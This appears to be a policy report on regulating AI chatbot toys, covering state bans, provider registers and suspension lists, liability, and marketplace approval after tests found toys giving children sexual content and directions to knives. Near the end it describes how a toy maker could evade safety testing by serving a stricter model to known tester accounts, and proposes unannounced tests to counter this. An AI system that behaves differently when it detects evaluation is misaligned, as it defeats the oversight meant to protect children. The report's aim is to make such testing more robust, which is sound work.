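California's law has no stated starting date, but under the state's general rule for new laws it should take effect on 1 January 2027, which would make it the four-year ban its supporters describe. The first draft of the bill covered toys for children aged 12 or under (California State Senate, 2025). The age limit was raised in the legislature, and by June the bill covered toys for those under 18, according to The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026).

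Neither ban depends on who supplies the model, so a suspended toy maker can't escape it by changing provider. A company might instead redesign the toy to fall outside the definition. New York takes its definition from an earlier law on AI companions, in New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). To meet it, a system must remember earlier interactions and the user's preferences, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a conversation about personal matters.

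A bear that kept no memory between conversations might therefore remain legal in New York, even if it told children where to find knives. Miko 3 remembered very little but still put emotional pressure on its users. California's looser definition mentions the ability to sustain a relationship as one way a chatbot meets social needs, and a court would have to decide whether a toy with little or no memory qualifies.

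If a ban defines prohibited toys by their behaviour, a model change could also affect whether a toy is legal. One model might answer a child's questions and stop, while another, with the same system prompt, might start asking whether she feels lonely. The maker could say that it had not designed the toy to do this, but testing the new model first would be safer. Such a ban therefore doesn't entirely remove the need for retesting.

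Both laws would probably cover a bear marketed to all ages, as Kumma was. California's law covers toys that a company designs, markets or makes for children's play. New York's uses a federal definition that depends on what the maker intended, but advertising and how consumers commonly see the product also count. Both laws cover only physical toys, so a child could still talk to a similar character in an app. Neither law forbids families from keeping a toy they already own.

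Enforcement also differs. California applies the remedies in its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which lets an injured person sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. This gives parents a right to sue that a provider's usage policy does not, but they have to show an injury. In New York, the attorney general brings the case and does not have to prove that the toy hurt anyone.

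New York's law may also have a gap in its enforcement against shops. It prohibits anyone from selling a chatbot toy, and *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it applies to both online and physical shops. But the enforcement clause lets the attorney general act only against an "operator", a company that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. An ordinary shop might argue that it does neither. The bill's first version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would have let the attorney general act against any person or company that broke the law.

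### Whether to stop sales while the rules are missing

Supporters argue that toys should not go on sale until safety rules for them exist. Steve Padilla, who wrote California's law, said it "hits the pause button" so the state can develop protections (Office of Senator Padilla). A California Legislature analysis lists Children Now, a children's advocacy group, as the bill's sponsor and PIRG's California branch among its supporters. New York Governor Kathy Hochul said that dangerous chatbots could manipulate children's feelings and put their privacy at risk (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*).

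Some of the supporters' evidence concerns products other than toys. Supporters cited to the California State Assembly the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot. Most chatbot toys are for children younger than he was. PIRG's tests of finished toys are more relevant, though they measure what the toys say to adult testers and not how they affect children.

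The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and prefers that governments study the toys, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). The California analysis also lists as opponents the state's retailers' association and the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. Opponents can cite Kumma's improvement. A ban treats the bear the same as the GoLabs panda, which failed PIRG's latest test, so where a ban applies, a toy maker gains nothing by making its chatbot safer.

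Whether to ban sales or require retesting depends largely on whether a suitable test exists. Until a regulator has one, a temporary ban protects children from failures that retesting could not catch. Once a regulator has one, a ban also keeps out toys that could pass the test. Studying the problem without a ban would leave unsafe toys on sale during the research.

However, neither state has arranged for the missing test. California's law contains only definitions and the ban, so it does not require any agency to write a standard. The first version of New York's law required four state officials to report within four years on the toys' risks and benefits, including how the toys respond to a child in danger, but the final law dropped that requirement. When the bans expire, legislators could face the same decision with evidence not much better than they have now.

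A state could also regulate how chatbots behave without banning toys. Hughes reports that in October 2026 New York passed a separate law against chatbot features that are unsafe for minors, such as those that foster emotional dependency or engage minors in sexual conversations. This law may cover some toys that the state's ban misses. Maryland's bill would have prohibited toys from generating any sexual or violent content. Such rules apply whichever model a toy uses, and give its maker a reason to retest after every model change.

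No language model is perfectly reliable. If a company's toys held 100,000 conversations a day and gave a prohibited reply in one of them, Maryland's maximum penalty would have been $50,000 a day. A regulator would probably not impose that, but a rule that allows no failures makes the outcome depend on the regulator's leniency. A pass mark would be fairer, and would require the same agreed test as a retesting duty.

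### Bills in Congress and other states

Two federal bills are still formally pending, but both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, introduced one of them in April. The *AI Children's Toy Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would ban making, importing, selling or distributing children's toys with AI chatbots nationwide, starting 180 days after it becomes law. One of Moore's reasons is that many of the toy makers use platforms whose developers say young children should not use them (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, 2026).

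The other bill, the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has advanced further but would do less. The Senate's commerce committee approved it on 5 August 2026. It would have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, study the toys' effects on children. It would also give the CPSC and the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, two years to send Congress a joint plan. It contains no ban or testing duty. It defines chatbots to include open-ended conversation whether or not the toy remembers the child, which would avoid the gap in New York's law.

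More states may act before the federal government does. Pennsylvania legislators held a hearing in September on a three-year ban (Altoona Mirror, *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys*, 2026), and in December consumer advocates urged other states to pass bans (Common Dreams, *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*, 2026). If Congress passed the Senate bill before its term ended, the joint plan would be due by early 2029, about two years before California's ban expires. The plan would have to include recommendations on any standards for "periodic independent reviews" of AI toys, but Congress or an agency would still have to make those recommendations binding.

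## Duties on model providers: identity checks, registers and shared suspensions

California and New York aim their bans at companies that make or sell chatbot toys. California's 2025 chatbot law, which the state's toy ban extends, places obligations on operators of companion chatbot platforms, according to the California Legislature. Neither state targets companies that only supply the model, although one provider may serve many toy makers.

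A law could require model providers to verify every developer's identity and ask whether its product is for minors. It could also require them to keep a register of children's products, confirm or deny that a named toy uses their model, and tell other providers when they suspend a toy maker.

### Questions and identity checks at sign-up

The first duty, to check developers' identities, follows from PIRG's complaint that most providers ask developers no substantive questions. Anthropic already asks whether a product is for minors. A legal duty would also require the developer to give its registered name, owners' names, website and a description of the product, and the provider to check these against public records.

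This would mainly help providers detect breaches, because they would know which accounts to watch. It would also make suspensions harder to evade, because checking a company's owners could reveal that it had been suspended under another name.

If a provider verified only the developers who say their product is for minors, a suspended toy maker would avoid the check by saying its product is not. Verifying everyone could drive away many developers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 developer accounts, 500 of them belonging to makers of children's products, and a lengthy identity check drives away one developer in 200. The provider would lose 5,000 accounts, ten times the number held by makers of children's products. A reasonable compromise would be to ask all developers whether their product is for minors, but verify identity only when an account's traffic exceeds what a hobby project would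 generate. A toy used in thousands of homes would soon require verification under this rule, but students could still experiment without it.

### A register of children's products

R.J. Cross of PIRG has said that an AI company should at least want a list of developers who plan products for children. Card networks already keep a similar register for risky trades. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), a bank must register a merchant before processing its online payments for gambling, adult content, tobacco or prescription drugs. The entry names the merchant's main owners, describes what the merchant sells and lists the owners' previous business relationships. A bank officer certifies that the bank has investigated and believes the entry is accurate.

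Mastercard charges the bank $500 a year for each registered merchant and can fine it up to $10,000 for failing to register one. If the bank ignores a warning, further fines rise to $25,000 a month. For online gambling in the US, the bank must also supply an independent certificate that the merchant checks its customers' ages, and report any changes within 30 days.

A register entry for a chatbot toy could give its age range, the exact AI model it uses, any other models its owner can select, and the date of its last safety test. The provider could then apply stricter classifiers to the toy maker's account. Registration would also help settle whether the provider's rules for children's products cover the toy. FoloToy gave no age range for its Kumma bear, but a company would find it hard to deny that a toy was a children's product after registering it as one.

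If providers kept separate registers, each would lose track of a toy when its maker left. If a regulator combined the registers, it would see Kumma's entry under OpenAI end and a new one begin under ByteDance or Mistral. It would then know that the model had changed and could ask for the new test results.

### Confirming which model a toy uses

In January 2026, 67 organisations and 42 individuals wrote to six toy companies, including Mattel, Miko and FoloToy, complaining that the companies were not open enough about which language models they used. According to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026), the letter asked them to publish their answers to two senators' inquiry. Cross also told Landymore that it is in the public interest for people to know which AI models they are interacting with.

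The letter asks toy makers to name their models, but sellers' claims have proved unreliable. A provider can check its own records. If providers had a duty to confirm or deny, a parent, reporter or shop could ask OpenAI about a specific toy, and OpenAI would have to say whether the toy used its models and whether it had suspended the maker.

OpenAI did part of this when it told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but it did not explain why FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. A duty to investigate would have required OpenAI to look for requests from FoloToy's bear under other accounts. Gateways would need the same duty, because a provider can't reliably say that a toy isn't using its models if the toy's requests might reach it under a gateway's name. The developer of an open-weight model usually couldn't tell whether a toy was using it.

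Providers could say whether they supply a children's product without revealing its system prompt or the price its maker pays. They may object that their customer lists are confidential, but OpenAI named FoloToy when it confirmed the suspension to NPR, as Veltman reported, and many toy companies advertise their supplier. Public confirmation would let outsiders report a faulty toy to the right provider. It would also make a suspension more damaging to the toy maker, because shops and parents could find out about it.

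### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

Card payments have a problem very like the one with AI models. A bank called an acquirer processes a shop's card payments. If the bank drops the shop for fraud, the shop can apply to another bank the next day. Mastercard therefore runs MATCH, a database of merchants that acquirers have terminated. (Its official name is now MATCH Pro.)

An acquirer must search MATCH before it signs up a merchant. If it decides to end the relationship and has reason to believe that one of eleven grounds applies, it must add the merchant to MATCH within five days of that decision. The grounds include fraud, illegal sales, insolvency, poor security for card data and breaches of Mastercard's rules. Some grounds have numerical thresholds. For example, chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute, are a ground for listing if they exceed 1.5 per cent of the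 merchant's transactions and total at least $5,000.

The search covers the merchant's name, address, website and tax number, and similar details for up to five owners. It also finds names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". If another bank lists the merchant within a year of the search, the bank that searched can see an alert. A bank that fails to search or to list a merchant risks a penalty, and may lose a case brought under Mastercard's rules by a bank that later takes on the merchant.

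Mastercard lets banks accept a merchant on its MATCH list, but few seem to do so. *Terminated merchant files*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains that most processors automatically reject businesses on MATCH or Visa's equivalent list. A listing lasts five years. The bank that made it can have it removed if it was a mistake, or if the merchant was listed for poor card security and has since fixed the problem. Merchants cannot appeal directly to Visa.

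These rules can be harsh on small businesses. Stripe gives the example of a shop with 125 Mastercard transactions in a month and six chargebacks totalling $6,250. If its bank closes its account, the shop qualifies for listing on MATCH even if it later wins all six disputes. It could then lose access to most card processors for five years.

Merchants have also complained about inconsistency. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that banks interpreted the chargeback rule differently before Mastercard clarified it, and expects more merchants to challenge their listings. Stripe's guide still gives a threshold of 1 per cent. Any company that can blacklist its customers would be tempted to use the threat to collect money, and Mastercard forbids banks to do this to merchants over minor matters.

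### Lantern's shared warnings

In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern, a voluntary program to combat child sexual exploitation. Meta (2023) explained that offenders removed from one service may move to another. A company that finds such abuse can send other members a "signal", such as a web address, a keyword, account details or a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file).

According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, someone must review the evidence by hand before a company uploads a signal. Companies that receive the signal must then investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a breach of their own policies, so Lantern does not ban anyone automatically.

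By the end of 2025 Lantern had 31 members, but only 15 contributed signals that year, up from eight the year before. They shared 983,602 signals, of which only 6,941, or 0.7 per cent, were account details, the information that would matter most for recognising a suspended toy maker. Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts as a result of the signals. Reporting is voluntary, so the true number may be higher.

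Meta shared information about a young man in Brazil who appeared to be coercing girls, and Roblox used it to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned. An AI provider could search in a similar way for new accounts belonging to a suspended toy company.

Lantern has safeguards that MATCH lacks. According to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, members agree not to accept signals directly from governments and must disclose any government request for access within 14 days. BSR also reviewed Lantern's expansion to financial companies, partly because losing access to banking can affect many other rights.

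AI providers could build on Lantern, since the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* names staff from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft alongside the coalition's board chair. The coalition also planned a 2026 working group for members that offer AI services. But Lantern covers sexual exploitation, so it would not apply to a toy that told a child where to find knives, and it would apply to a toy's explicit conversation only if the provider treated that conversation as sexual exploitation.

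### A list of suspended toy makers

A shared suspension list for AI providers could combine MATCH's compulsory search with Lantern's rule that each company investigates for itself. Under this system, OpenAI would have reported FoloToy's suspension in November 2025, naming the company, its owners, the bear and the rule FoloToy had broken. Mistral, whose model FoloToy already offered, would have received an alert, tested the bear and decided whether to keep supplying FoloToy.

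MATCH's five-year term would suit toys badly. FoloToy would stay on the list until November 2030, even though Kumma behaved better in PIRG's later tests. MATCH's exception for card security is a better model. A merchant listed for a card security problem can come off the list when a certified examiner confirms that it has fixed the problem, and it can apply directly to Mastercard if its bank won't. A toy maker could likewise come off the list once an independent laboratory has tested the repaired toy, which would give the company a reason to fix the toy instead of hiding.

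Sharing suspensions would not be enough without better detection. Even if every other provider refused to accept the small seller in the earlier example until it complied, the seller would comply from the start only if the chance of detection were above 56 per cent. It could still avoid the providers' requirements by downloading an open-weight model.

A shared list would create legal risks. Competition law in the US and the EU can treat an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. This risk is lower if each provider makes its own decision, and would be lower still if a law required the reports. Block (2026), a payments company in Lantern, has said that companies need stronger ways to share such information with each other. Privacy is easier to protect, because a report about a toy maker could describe what the toy did without including any child's words.

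Making the list fair is harder, because one provider's mistake could cut a company off from all the others. A provider might also list a lawful product, such as a sex-education app for teenagers, simply because it found the product embarrassing. The law should limit the grounds for listing to specific harms and require the provider to give the company its reasons. An independent body should hear appeals within days, because a toy company listed by mistake in November could lose its Christmas sales before a slower appeal ended. If a government agency ran the list, officials could put pressure on companies whose products they disliked, so it would be safer for a court or tribunal to hear appeals.

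### Strict providers and lax ones

A provider that introduced these duties alone would lose some customers to its rivals. Toy makers are probably too small a group for their departure to matter much to OpenAI or Google. The inconvenience to everyone else who signs up is a bigger drawback, but a short question adds little. Anthropic already asks one and remains a leading provider.

Children would lose more from this competition than the strict provider would. Careful toy makers could answer the strict provider's questions and stay, while careless ones would move to whichever provider asked the fewest. The strict provider's record would improve even if the number of unsafe toys stayed the same.

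Mastercard can make banks check the list because they need its network and it can penalise those that don't check. AI providers don't share a network whose owner could set rules for them all. They could make a voluntary agreement, but any provider could stay out and take the customers that the others refused. Only a law could impose the duties on every provider, at least within one country.

Companies will try to influence what such a law covers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state chatbot rules. An exemption for APIs or cloud services would be especially damaging, because toy makers usually buy access to models through them.

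A national law would also be simpler than separate state laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age verification, and prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. Confirming which model a toy uses would fit that approach, since it requires no proof of age from children or parents.

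### Liability for a toy maker's product

A legislature could instead make providers pay for harm and let them decide how to prevent it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to do this in September 2025, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. It would let people sue an AI system's developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) that the bill covers AI components inside larger products, so it could apply to the model in a toy. Developers also couldn't assume that a risk was obvious to a user under 18.

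The bill would refuse to enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This might weaken indemnity clauses like the one in Meta's Llama licences.

Under the bill, a toy maker that substantially modified the AI system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer and have the same liability. Barnes & Thornburg explain that a substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, use or design that the developer has not authorised. A provider that bans children's products might therefore argue that any toy maker using its model has made such a change. If courts agreed, a provider could reduce its liability by writing a strict policy, whether or not it enforced the policy. The bill could prevent this by letting a provider rely on its ban only if it had asked what the customer's product was and acted on the answer.

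Liability that depends on what a company knows could also discourage model providers from asking about their customers' products. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill outlined in Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*, would ban AI companies from providing AI companions to minors. It would also punish companies that knowingly make sexual companions available to minors. If that rule reached model providers, a provider that never asked could more easily deny knowledge. A duty to ask would remove that defence.

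Two proposals from autumn 2026 are broader. In October, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A child hurt by a toy could be such a third party, since the provider's contract is with the toy maker. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws, which might include the toy bans in California and New York.

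Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for replacing chatbot companies' voluntary commitments with a duty of care. For a model provider, reasonable steps could include asking about children's products and acting on reports of harm. But families would have to prove that the model caused an injury, which is hard when the toy maker wrote the system prompt and chose the filter. Much of what worries parents, such as an explicit conversation, may also leave no injury that a court would recognise. Liability therefore complements the four duties but can't replace them.

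### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models. Since August 2025, providers have had to document a new model's capabilities and limits, the tasks and kinds of product it is meant for, its usage policy and its technical requirements, and to keep the documents up to date. This information could help a toy maker decide when to retest a toy. But the act does not require providers to ask whether a customer's product is for children, or to tell other providers when they suspend a customer.

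The act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This is narrower than Brookings's summary, which says the act bans "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children". A toy bear that merely answers a question about knives might not break the ban. Because the ban concerns the finished AI system, a toy maker is more likely than its model provider to break it.

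The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further towards making providers responsible. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. An injured child's family could therefore argue that the model was a defective component of the toy. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it would not help a family whose child had only heard something unsuitable.

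### Foreign providers and open-weight models

A US law would have little effect on a provider that US courts couldn't reach. Durbin and Hawley's bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and the attorney general would publish a list of these agents. A developer without an agent could not offer its AI systems in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban. The AI Act similarly requires most model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

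The bill's rule for deployers may be more effective. A toy maker could be liable in place of the model's developer if the developer was insolvent or a court couldn't reach it. Otherwise, the toy maker could usually leave the case unless it had modified or misused the system. Toy makers would then have a financial reason to choose a provider that could be sued, which would make lax foreign providers less attractive. The rule would have less effect on a toy maker that is itself abroad, such as FoloToy. The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but like other pending bills it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

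Open-weight models are harder to cover because a toy maker can use one without opening an account with anyone. Many small companies will still pay a host to run the model, and a law could give hosts the same duties as providers. An October 2025 California law created obligations for platforms that host generative AI systems, as part of the state's rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).

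A toy maker that runs the model on its own server would escape all four duties. Only rules that apply to the toy maker or to the businesses selling its products could affect its toys.

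## Duties on marketplaces: approval before sale and removal

A marketplace can refuse to list a talking toy bear without knowing which model generates its replies. If Amazon removes the bear, the maker can't get the listing back by switching from OpenAI to Mistral or by running an open-weight model on its own server. It has to satisfy Amazon or sell somewhere else. A small seller that relies on one marketplace may therefore fear removal more than suspension by a model provider, because switching models would restore its toys' speech but not its access to the marketplace's customers.

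A marketplace controls only its own sales. A maker can sell from its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma, or list the toy on another platform. Toys that children already own keep working, and their maker can still change the model they use.

### November and December 2026

On 7 November 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times reported that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) described a plush bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. Amazon began removing the toy after the outlet made enquiries.

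Removing one listing may achieve little. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a plush bunny, possibly the same one, that returned to Amazon under a different seller 48 hours after its removal. Alliance 4 Children, a British campaign group that had tested the bunny, reported its return, and Amazon removed the second listing too.

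Later that month PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, for which it tested seven chatbot toys, six of them bought on Amazon. The topics again included sex and dangerous objects. Press accounts describe the results for six of the seven toys.

| Toy | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Explicit sexual detail in long conversations; places to find knives; step-by-step instructions for lighting a match |
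| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Explicit sexual advice; places to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags |
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 | Protested less than before when a researcher ended a conversation; chatbot can be turned off completely |
| Grok (Curio) | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Kamomo (Ropet) | Listened whenever it was on; photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode that is meant to prevent new photos |

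These accounts, by Daily Voice, Giella and others, don't name the models inside the toys. A shop could act on the results without knowing the model, but a provider would first have had to find out whether the panda's maker was its customer.

NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys in the same month, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). One was the Contixo cat that described massacres. Another, the Smile Leizi AI Companion, kept switching from English to Mandarin for no apparent reason. The third, Fitkol's B.B. Hue, a rabbit sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple" and "playground". Smile said it had withdrawn some toys voluntarily. A shop can reject a toy because it doesn't work as advertised, even if the fault is one that a provider's usage policy is unlikely to forbid, such as bad spelling.

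On 23 November more than 155 organisations and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay about chatbot toys (Verghese 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, a press release from Fairplay). They demanded that the two companies suspend sales of all chatbot toys that children under 16 are likely to use until independent tests show that the toys are safe, including for children's mental development and privacy. They also demanded that the companies warn families who had already bought one and offer refunds. One of their reasons was that makers can change the AI in these toys remotely at any time, so "a toy that behaves one way today could behave very differently tomorrow".

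Amazon first answered that it requires outside sellers to obey the law. By 2 December it was removing AI toys from unapproved brands and said brands would need approval in advance. According to Fairplay, the removals included toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo, Fitkol and Ebloma. eBay went further on 4 December. A spokesperson quoted by Faisal (2026) in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* said the company now prohibits the sale worldwide of toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot".

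### What the three retailers require

| Retailer | Rule | Toys covered | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Approval of the brand before sale | AI-enabled toys; AI companions for adults remain on sale | Removals in the US and Canada |
| eBay | Ban | Toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion chatbot | Worldwide |
| Walmart | Block on toys that do not meet its certification requirements | AI-powered or internet-connected toys marketed to children | Not stated |

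Amazon requires advance approval for few products, among them fire extinguishers, car tyres and life jackets. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* that, to be approved, an AI toy must offer an experience suitable for children, obey privacy law and get parents' consent where the law requires it. TechSpot adds that the toy needs a content filter and parental controls, and that parents must be able to review and delete their child's data.

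These conditions leave out most of what a toy maker would need to know. "Suitable for children" could mean that the toy passed 300 test conversations or only that its maker declared it suitable. In other screened categories, Amazon may ask sellers for liability insurance, outside laboratory tests or continuing tests, but it has not said which of these applies to AI toys. It is also unclear whether approval lapses when the toy's AI model changes. Rachel Franz of Fairplay has asked Amazon to make the process transparent and to develop it with experts on children.

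In *Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up*, Hale (2026) reports searching Amazon's US store on 3 December and still finding AI toys labelled for children. Franz told Giella that a few had "slipped through the cracks". Amazon had not announced a general removal outside the US and Canada. In *Breaking News*, Verghese (2026) quotes Franz urging Amazon to follow eBay's example worldwide.

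Sellers can also misstate the age group a toy is meant for. Many of the listings that the coalition examined said "for kids 3+" in the title but gave an age range of 16 to 18 in the settings. Amazon still sells AI companions for adults, so a seller could move the same teddy bear into that category. Software that compares a listing's title with its age settings could catch the most obvious cases. eBay's wording is harder to evade because it covers toys either designed or advertised for children, but the maker of a talking homework robot might say that the word "companion" doesn't apply to its product.

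Walmart's statement is hard to reconcile with its sale of the Contixo cat, which it offered online until NBC News contacted it. The cat may have met the certification requirements, the block may have failed to stop it, or Walmart may have introduced the block later. If the cat met the requirements, one can learn little from the certificate about the toy's conversation.

### American law on marketplaces

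Amazon and eBay acted voluntarily, so either could relax its rule after Christmas. Whether the law could make them keep their rules depends partly on how it classifies marketplaces. A shop that buys toys and resells them is a retailer, but Amazon argues that it often just stores and delivers other sellers' goods.

The CPSC challenged that argument in July 2021, in a case over more than 400,000 items that Amazon had stored and shipped for outside sellers. They included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, hairdryers without protection against electric shock and children's nightwear that burned too easily. US law treats a company that only receives, stores or transports goods as a logistics provider, which has no duty to recall them. In July 2024 the commission decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor because it did much more than this, such as handling returns and controlling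 contact with customers. Amazon had already told buyers about a "potential" safety problem and given them credit. The commission found this inadequate, and in January 2025 it ordered Amazon to send clearer warnings and refund buyers who proved they had destroyed or disposed of the goods.

Amazon sued the CPSC in federal court in Maryland in March 2025. It repeated that it was a logistics provider and also argued that the commission could not constitutionally act as both prosecutor and judge.

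The dispute has limited relevance to chatbot toys. The order covers only goods that pass through Amazon's warehouses, so it doesn't apply to a toy bear that the seller posts directly to the buyer. More importantly, a distributor's duties concern hazards that the CPSC recognises, and the agency has said it does not regulate content. It could order Amazon to recall a bear because its battery catches fire, but on the agency's present view it probably couldn't order a recall because the bear explains how to light a match.

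Courts have disagreed about whether families can sue a marketplace. In 2020 a California appeal court held that Amazon could be liable to a woman whose replacement laptop battery, bought from an outside seller, exploded. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in the case of a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control, because Amazon had never owned the remote. Both cases involved physical injuries, unlike most complaints about chatbot toys.

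Since June 2023, another federal law, the INFORM Consumers Act, has required marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and tax number of outside sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 of revenue in a year. The law doesn't require marketplaces to ask what a toy says, but it should make it harder for a removed seller to return under another name. A new account can still make up to 199 sales before the duty begins.

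### European rules for marketplaces

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives marketplaces more specific duties. A marketplace must remove a dangerous product within two working days of an order from a national authority, and deal with a safety complaint from anyone else within three working days. When a maker recalls a product, the marketplace must also contact every affected buyer it can identify.

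The last duty would be especially useful for toys, because Amazon has the buyers' addresses and could warn parents on the day a toy failed a test. The AI provider sees conversations but doesn't know which families own the toy, and a small seller may have disappeared.

The Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to collect traders' names, contact details and registration numbers before they can sell, and to make reasonable efforts to check that information. The marketplace must also make random checks of products against official databases. But it doesn't have to examine every listing, and it is generally not liable for an illegal product until it learns about the product. These rules help to remove toys after somebody else has found a fault, but they don't amount to approval before sale.

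It is also debatable which conversations make a toy illegal in Europe today. The current toy directive doesn't cover mental health, but the regulation that will replace it in 2030 does. The General Product Safety Regulation may fill part of the gap, because it covers risks that the toy rules omit and its preamble mentions the mental health of children who use connected products. No court has settled how that regulation applies to talking toys. The UK government has consulted on marketplaces' duties, but campaigners complain that it has yet to act.

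Consumer Federation of America's *Unsafe and Online* describes unsafe goods as a persistent problem on marketplaces under all these laws, in the EU, the UK and the US. A duty to check AI toys would therefore have to specify what the marketplace must check.

### An approval that survives a model change

Amazon says that brands must get approval. If it approves only the brand, a toy company could pass using a model with strong safeguards in December, switch to a cheap one in January and keep its approval. Each approval should cover one toy in one configuration. The maker would declare the exact model version, the company that runs it, the system prompt, the filter settings and any other models that the toy's owner can select.

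The marketplace should also record which phone app and server the toy uses. Factories often sell the same toy under several brand names, so a bunny that returns with a new name and seller may still need the same app. Amazon's staff could then find the copies without waiting for campaigners to recognise the toy from its photograph.

The maker would have to tell the marketplace before changing anything it had declared, and supply new test results if it changed provider. If its provider suddenly suspended it, the maker could keep the listing only by switching to a model that had already passed the tests or by turning the chatbot off. This condition would also affect toys already sold, at least while the maker still wanted to sell new ones.

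A dishonest maker would say nothing, so the marketplace also needs unannounced tests. Suppose Amazon renewed approvals once a year and did no other testing. A maker could switch to a worse model on the day after renewal, and children would use it for a year before anyone checked. Now suppose Amazon also tests each toy at random times, four times a year on average. Whichever day the maker chose, the average wait until the next test would be three months, and the chance of escaping a test for six months would be

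*e*<sup>−4 × 0.5</sup> = 13.5 per cent.

With 12 tests a year, the average wait would fall to one month and the chance of escaping a test for six months would fall to 0.25 per cent. Testing 50 toys four times a year would take 200 tests. If each needs a new $99 toy and $200 of a tester's time, the programme would cost $59,800 a year, which Amazon could pay itself or recover from sellers.

Testers should buy the toys through ordinary customer accounts and talk to them in ordinary homes. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. A toy maker could do the same more easily, by using a stricter model for any toy registered to Amazon's offices.

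A yearly renewal would still help catch companies that had stopped answering letters. The marketplace could also hold back part of each toy's price until the renewal. If it held back $30 on each of 1,000 toy bears, it would have $30,000 to refund buyers if the maker disappeared or switched to an untested model. The maker would then have a financial reason to avoid doing either after the sale.

The marketplace could check which model a toy uses by asking the provider, or by repeating the questions from the approval test and looking for a change in the pattern of answers. Software updates and faulty speech recognition would cause some false alarms, so a changed pattern should lead to a new safety test rather than immediate removal.

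### Gateways as enforcers

A gateway would detect a change of model sooner than any shop, because each request specifies the model. If a toy maker switched from GPT-5.1 to an open-weight model within the same gateway, the gateway's records would show it within seconds.

A gateway could therefore ask customers whether their product is for children and, if so, limit them to the models the product was tested with. It could also turn off automatic fallbacks for these customers, so that an outage at one provider didn't switch the product to an untested model. These restrictions would still apply if the maker changed provider through the gateway, which no single provider can ensure.

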